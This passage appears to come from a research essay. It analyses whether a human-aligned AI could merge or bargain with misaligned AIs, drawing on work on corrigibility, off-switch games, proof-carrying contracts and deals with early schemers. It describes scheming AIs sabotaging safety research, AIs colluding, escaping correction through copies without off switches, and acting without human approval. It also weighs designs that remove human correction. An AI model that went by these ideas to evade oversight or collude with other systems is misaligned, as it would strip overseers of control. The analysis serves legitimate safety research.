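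The closest feasible experiment would give three agents, X, Y and H, 100 units of computing time to divide. X's score would depend on how much simulated freight it moved and Y's on how many theorems it proved. H would do jobs for a panel of people, who would score the results. Any two agents could outvote the third and take its units. To merge, agents would write instructions for a successor and hand over their units. The researchers would then switch the original agents off, run the successor and score what it achieved for each of them, because otherwise the agents would only be talking about a merger.

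The most important comparison would replace H with Z, a third misaligned agent that needs as many units as H but wants, for example, to render pictures of waterfalls. If two of the three agents merged at random in every game, each agent would be left out a third of the time. If H were left out in half the games and Z in a third, something about acting for humans would be making the other agents less willing to merge with H. Researchers would need about 140 games with H and 140 with Z to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

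They could then change one thing at a time:

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Show or hide which agent acts for people | Whether X and Y use the label to find each other |
| Destroy 20 or 40 of the units if two agents overrule the third | Whether costly conflict brings all three together, as in case B |
| Give H a rule that limits what the others may do | Whether H's demands on others cost it more than its share does |
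| Let the panel cancel H's promises | Whether human control makes H a worse partner |
| Use three copies of one model, or models from three companies | Whether a common origin matters more than goals |

The hardest part would be giving X and Y goals they really pursue. Stating the goals in the instructions may not be enough, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models put in barely more effort for outcomes they claimed to prefer. Researchers could train the goals into X and Y, then check before the games that X works harder when more freight is at stake.

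Even so, X and Y would begin as models that a company had trained to be helpful to people. If they let H in, it might be because some of that training still affected them, and the result would be little evidence of how systems behave when such training has failed. Researchers could start from models without it, but these are much worse at following the rules of a game.

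## Whether a human-aligned system can sign, and what would keep it in

If the people behind H can cancel its promises, X and Y can't be sure H will keep an agreement it signs. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that a corrigible AI, one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works, seemingly can't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. Dai thinks this matters because an AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of its competitiveness.

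Corrigibility in this sense also covers whatever the AI builds. Otherwise H could escape correction by making a copy of itself without an off switch. So if H stays corrigible and helps X and Y build a joint successor, H's overseers must be able to stop or rewrite that successor. They would then control all 100 units of the merged resources, including the 80 that X and Y put in. X and Y would not agree to that. If H instead helps build a successor that its overseers can't stop or rewrite, H is no longer corrigible.

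This argument has a gap, because how people bind themselves is a separate problem from how they use an AI to act for them. If people could permanently give up some machines, and X and Y could verify this, a fully corrigible H could negotiate the deal. Similarly, an ambassador can deliver a ratified treaty even though the government can recall the ambassador at any time. X and Y need to know what H's overseers could undo after signing, which depends partly on how H's makers design it.

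### Three designs for H

Suppose H, the human-aligned system, obeys human correction at all times. It can still swap electricity for chips if both sides deliver at the same moment, because the trade is complete before anyone can order H to cancel it. It can also join an alliance in which each member keeps its own forces. But it can't credibly promise to hand over its hardware for good, because people could later order it to take the hardware back. Obeying correction lets people fix any mistake H makes, but it limits H to short deals and loose partnerships.

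Obedience also takes time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, imagine two countries whose AIs both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each AI can act at once, wait for human approval or shut itself off. These are one AI's payoffs if neither shuts off:

| | The other acts | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| It acts | 3 | 4 |
| It waits | 2 | 6 |

If the other AI were switched off, each would prefer to wait, getting 5 instead of 4. But an AI that expects its rival to act does better by acting too. Two AIs that would each defer to people if they were alone can therefore both end up acting without permission. X and Y have nobody to wait for, so an H that always obeys would often get the 2. The payoffs are invented, but the problem is realistic if events move faster than a committee can decide.

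Under a different design, H may bind itself once people approve. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that follow their principals' instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. Before such an H signed, its overseers could study a proposed merger for as long as the talks allowed, and could refuse it. After signing, they could still correct H on everything the agreement didn't cover, but they couldn't order it to take its hardware back, and they couldn't correct an error in the agreement itself, such as a bad description of what people want. A clause could let all the parties reopen the agreement together, but X and Y would have no reason to fix a mistake that benefited them.

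X and Y would also ask whether the right people had approved. A commenter on *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a forum post about deals between people and AIs, says that individual technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their government, let alone for humanity. If a company signs and its government then seizes the data centre, X and Y have a promise from a company that no longer controls the machines. They would therefore want the consent of everyone who could physically reach the machines.

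Finally, H might act on human values without letting anyone correct it. It could then sign as easily and quickly as X or Y. But if its makers got its values slightly wrong, nobody could fix the error, and it would pass into the joint successor.

An H that starts out deferring to people could also end up like this. In the theory that Agrawal and colleagues build on, an AI waits for approval because it isn't sure what people want. Let μ be the value it expects an action to have for people, σ its uncertainty about that value, and β a measure of how erratically people decide. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the AI waits only when

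|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With β = 1 and σ = 2, the system asks about any action it rates between −2 and 2. If it learns enough to halve σ, it asks only about actions it rates between −0.5 and 0.5. It carries out actions rated above 0.5 without asking, and shuts itself off rather than carry out one rated below −0.5. So an H that defers only because it is unsure will stop asking as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

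| Design | What people can still correct after signing | What X and Y can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| H always obeys | Everything H still controls | Simultaneous swaps, and alliances for as long as H's overseers like them |
| H may bind itself with approval | Everything outside the agreement | The agreement, if the right people approved it |
| People can't correct H | Nothing | The agreement, if H is the system it appears to be |

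Binding with approval looks like the best compromise for a merger. Its weak point is the approval, since the overseers would have to judge a contract between systems much cleverer than they are, probably with H as their main adviser.

### What each side has to check

X and Y need to know who can override H, and whether H has declared all its hardware, since a hidden data centre could start a new H after the merger. They need to know H's goals only well enough to write them into the successor and to predict what H would do if it could cheat. H has to check the same things about X and Y, and also that the successor running on the chips is the one they agreed to build. H's overseers have to check H, because H might concede more of their interests than they would like.

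Each side's strength may be the hardest thing to establish. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* points out that nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of winning a war, and that no such war has taken place. Suppose X and Y think that together they would beat H nine times in ten, while H thinks it would win four times in ten. If war destroys 20 of the 100 units, the pair expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 from fighting and H expects 0.4 × 80 = 32. A settlement would have to give the two sides at least 104 units in total to satisfy both, but there are only 100 to divide.

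Goldstein is writing about conflict between AIs and humans, who may analyse evidence very differently from each other. X, Y and H can all run the same simulations, so they might find it easier to agree on the odds, though they would still have reason to bluff.

Some agreements don't require anyone to inspect another party's mind. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a system in which an AI agent has to prove that each action keeps to a contract before the action can run. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and get a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300-euro fee.

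The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock rejects it. Later, the agent asks for its fee before the visa arrives and gets nothing. Once the agent can prove that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If it can't prove this within 30 days, the family gets its money back. The family and the agency have to trust the Airlock's software, the proof checker, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world, but not each other or the agent.

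An Airlock could help even an always-obedient H. If X and H each placed some chips in the Airlock's custody and it released both lots at the same time, H's overseers couldn't withdraw halfway through the exchange, and neither side would have to hand over its chips first.

A merger is much harder to write as a contract. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the system only for one agent under one contract, and they acknowledge that enforcing a contract can't help if its terms are wrong. When a clause needs judgement, the parties choose an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and accept its verdict as true. An expert can rate hotels tolerably well, but if it had to judge whether people's lives were going well, X would have a strong incentive to look for situations that the expert misjudged. An Airlock also runs on physical machines, which a superintelligence might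 be able to seize.

The behaviour of present AI agents is a reason not to rely on promises alone. In a commerce simulation described in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models made 525 checkable promises to send each other money or products, and kept about a third of them. They kept 56.9 per cent of the promises in emails that the researchers classed as misaligned, but only 31.5 per cent of those in neutral emails. Only 58 of the promises were in misaligned emails, and the agents may have forgotten many of the others. X and Y would presumably have better memories, but they wouldn't necessarily be more honest.

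### When a deal changes who is stronger

Even if all three systems know exactly how strong they are, a deal can fail because their strengths will change. Goldstein calls this a power shift. A party that is getting stronger can't easily promise to be generous later, since it will then be able to demand better terms.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 units a year for two years, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of each year's prize. Together, X and Y have an 80 per cent chance of beating H this year, but H is improving so fast that they would have only a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 80 × 2 = 128 units to them. If they wait, H could give them all 100 units this year, but next year it would offer them only what a war would then be worth to them, which is 0.1 × 80 = 8. The total of 108 is less than 128, so they attack. A binding agreement that gave them 140 units over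 the two years and H 60 would have been better for everyone, because the war is worth 128 to them and only 32 to H.

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AIs improve. H has an advantage here because its overseers can slow it down, while nobody can do that to X or Y. The human control that makes H a doubtful merger partner could also make it less threatening to X and Y if it stays separate. They would still want to monitor the limit, because the overseers could lift it.

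Some concessions change the balance of power between the parties. Goldstein's examples include the Golan Heights, whose high ground gives its holder a military advantage, and an AI's off switch. If X and Y demand that people give up H's off switch before a merger, people will have less to bargain with in any later talks. They would be safer giving it up only when the successor takes over, and only for the resources that H puts in.

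Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs may lack *focal points*, the obvious lines that let enemies limit a war without discussing it. Human armies can recognize a coastline, a civilian or a nuclear weapon, and each side can expect the other to notice when someone crosses such a line. In Goldstein's example, both sides get a payoff of 0.4 if they keep a war limited and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing what the other does, so both need some sign of what the other will do. An AI may have no civilians, and then people would have nothing similar to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians.

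H shares some focal points with X and Y because it too depends on data centres and power stations. All three could refrain from attacking cooling plants, for example. But H most wants to protect people, and X and Y may have nothing comparable to protect. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that rivals publish price lists. H could announce in its list that anyone who destroyed a city would lose a data centre of a stated size. X might well believe the threat, because H could destroy machines without hurting anyone it cares about, but the threat wouldn't work for data centres inside cities.

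These ideas apply better to H than to unaided humans facing a superintelligence. Goldstein leaves out AIs dramatically stronger than people because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict with people. H is weaker than X or Y, but they could still lose a lot in a war with it.

### What could keep H in

H might control something the others need. Suppose it runs the only factory that makes a lens for chip-making machines, and X and Y would need three years to build another. If they would lose 15 of the 100 units by going without lenses for that long, they would be willing to give H up to 15 to keep it in. This protection fades as they stockpile lenses or build their own factory, and they might capture H's factory intact. So the factory could help H get into a merger, but H would need a lasting agreement to stay in.

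Making H easier to check helps because admitting a member takes resources, which can use up what the others gain from peace. H's overseers could keep full records of its training and publish the rules for overriding it. But X and Y might also use better checking tools on each other and merge sooner. The tools help H most if X and Y already know how to trust each other and H is hard to verify.

H could also stay out of the merger and agree with X and Y on a division of resources. It would keep its own chips and land, and people could keep their power to correct it because it wouldn't be building a joint successor. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, because a border gives both sides a clear line to respect. Even with a border, H would have 20 per cent of the strength and the merged X and Y would have 80. The border would protect H only while the merged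 system would lose more by attacking than it would gain from H's territory.

A mixed arrangement may be better. H could put 15 of its 20 units into the joint successor and keep 5 under human control, enough to look after people if the successor failed. X and Y might suspect that the 5 units were the start of an army, so H would probably have to open them to inspection. Unlike the other merger designs, this one leaves people something they can correct after signing.

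The joint successor needs protection from its members. If any two of them can amend its goals, X and Y can vote to remove H's goals right after the merger. If all three have to agree, H is safe from that, but any one member can block the correction of a mistake that benefits it. To vote, each member would also have to survive the merger as a small system with a cryptographic key and no weapons.

H's overseers could hold a key that froze the successor for a week but couldn't redirect it. This would let them stop a disaster without letting them take X's share. X and Y would worry about blackmail, since the overseers could threaten to freeze everything until they got better terms. Limiting the overseers to one freeze a year would reduce that risk while preserving a small part of corrigibility. But neither a key nor an amendment rule can help if the successor works out how to get around its own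 rules.

### Deals made in advance

People could also make deals before X and Y are powerful. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q working at an AI company in March 2028. It would like power but has little chance of taking it, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. In December, the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, and AIs eventually take over.

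Redwood Research thinks people could have avoided this by paying CoCo-Q to show them how it was misaligned, report security holes and stop the sabotage. The money would go to a foundation with trustees who represented the AI's interests. They would invest most of it until people had better tools for checking whether CoCo-Q had kept its word.

Redwood Research compares this to a coalition game in which the early AI can side with people or with the later AI. People have a big advantage because they already exist and can negotiate. In the running example, they could make a deal with an early Y before anyone had built X, when X couldn't make a better offer. Once Y had committed itself to the human side, it would no longer be available as a partner for X. Redwood Research also compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope of a reward from the attackers,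 which has had mixed results in the past.

The hard part is convincing the AI that people will keep their promise. Suppose an early AI has a 1 per cent chance of controlling the future on its own, and values each extra bit of the future equally. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, they have to offer it just over 1.1 per cent of the future. If it thinks the chance is only 20 per cent, they have to offer more than 5 per cent. A very large offer may be even less believable. People could offer much less to an AI that would be satisfied with a modest amount, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for offering deals to such AIs is extremely strong.

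The same commenter suggests varying the training data between generations of AI, so that a misaligned AI is less likely to share its successor's goals. That would make siding with people more attractive to it.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes deals in which an AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People pay later if they can verify that the AI complied and will spend the money acceptably. Both conditions are sensible, but each gives people an excuse not to pay, which a cautious AI would notice.

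*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic that human promises can be credible, but recommends relying on them as little as possible. It favours small, quick, irreversible payments in return for things people can check at once, such as evidence that the AI is misaligned. A promise never to take over is much harder to check. The post adds that each side must gain from a deal and believe the other's offer, and that the deal fails if any of these conditions fails completely.

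An AI may doubt that the offer is real. Researchers can already give models false beliefs by training them on tens of thousands of invented documents, so an AI could suspect that the foundation and its bank account are part of a test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that policies of honesty towards AIs could be more credible if they appealed to people's moral intuitions, which would give people another reason to keep their promises.

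People also have to be careful when making deals with AI, because an early AI could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get a better price, as a reader of Redwood Research's post on deals points out. If AI progresses very fast, there may be little time between models that people can control without paying them and models too powerful to need the money. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, experts disagree about what a deal would look like and whether it is worth considering.

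These proposals concern deals with people, but H could make them more reliable. People could give H control of the payment and give up the power to order it back. Y might trust that more than a company's promise, provided it could verify H. An H that always obeyed would add nothing, because its overseers could tell it not to pay. Even with a reliable H, timing matters, because the early AIs in Redwood Research's proposal have almost no chance of taking over, while a Y with 35 per cent of the strength can ask for much more.

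### More than one human-aligned system

People might have several AIs on their side. Suppose X has 40 per cent of the total strength, Y has 35, and two human-aligned systems, H1 and H2, have 13 and 12. Any group with more than half wins. X can win with any one partner, but the other three can beat X only if they all combine.

If the four join one at a time, X turns a losing group into a winning one whenever it arrives second or third. That happens in half of the possible orders, so X's Shapley value is 1/2. Y, H1 and H2 have 1/6 each, although Y is nearly three times as strong as H1. If H1 and H2 pool their resources into a single system with 25 per cent, any two of the three systems can win, so each has a value of 1/3. Humanity's side had the same total before pooling.

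But pooling changes how X can bargain. Before pooling, X could offer H1 a tenth of the prize, then drop H1 on finding that H2 would accept a twentieth. Afterwards, X has to take both or neither. Y's value doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, and the whole gain comes from X, so Y has good reason to help the two human-aligned systems pool.

If no promises bind, pooling H1 and H2 can also protect H1 from removal. In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, X, Y and H2 could remove H1 and then stay together, because none of them would have more than half of the remaining 87 units of strength. H2 would get 12/87 of the prize, about 14 per cent. If H1 and H2 pooled instead, X and Y wouldn't remove the pooled system, and it would get 25 per cent. H2 would refuse to help remove H1 if it thought H1 acted for the same people, and X and Y couldn't trust each other enough to do it without H2. But if H1 and H2 answer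 to different governments, they might come to see each other as rivals.

Dai's argument applies here too. H1 and H2 are both corrigible, but each obeys different people, so they can't pool until their overseers agree on who may correct the combined system. One workable rule might let either group of overseers stop the system but require both to agree to any change in its goals. The overseers would benefit from settling this before talks with X begin, since X has strong reason to make one side a separate offer.

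### Whether people should want H to join

H joining the merger is good for people only if the terms are better than what they could get outside it. Suppose H is promised 20 units in a merger but would get 10 from a division of resources. People benefit from the merger only if H's description of human goals is right and the successor follows it. Outside the merger, they can still correct H's mistakes, but X and Y might attack and take everything.

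If H's description has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the successor has a 90 per cent chance of following it, joining is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4 units to people. If X and Y have a 50 per cent chance of leaving H alone, staying out is worth 5, so joining is clearly better. But if the first two chances are only 50 per cent each, joining is also worth 5, and people would have given up the power to correct H without gaining anything in return. These numbers are made up, but they show why people who doubt that H is human-aligned should be reluctant to let it sign anything permanent.

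It also matters what the merged agent would do with the other 80 units. Moving freight and proving theorems may be pointless but wouldn't be cruel. If Y wanted to create minds that suffered, H's hardware and skills might help it create more of them, and people might prefer a smaller share without Y as a partner. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* makes a similar point about advance deals. If an early AI's values are much worse than those expected of a later one, people might prefer to take their chances with the later one. According to the post, people probably won't know enough about either AI's values for this to settle the matter very often.

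If people are unsure, the mixed arrangement is probably the best place to start, because they would then lose 15 units instead of all 20 if the successor turned out to be bad. They can put in more later only if X and Y still want it, which is a reason to negotiate while people own power stations and chip factories that X and Y can't yet replace.
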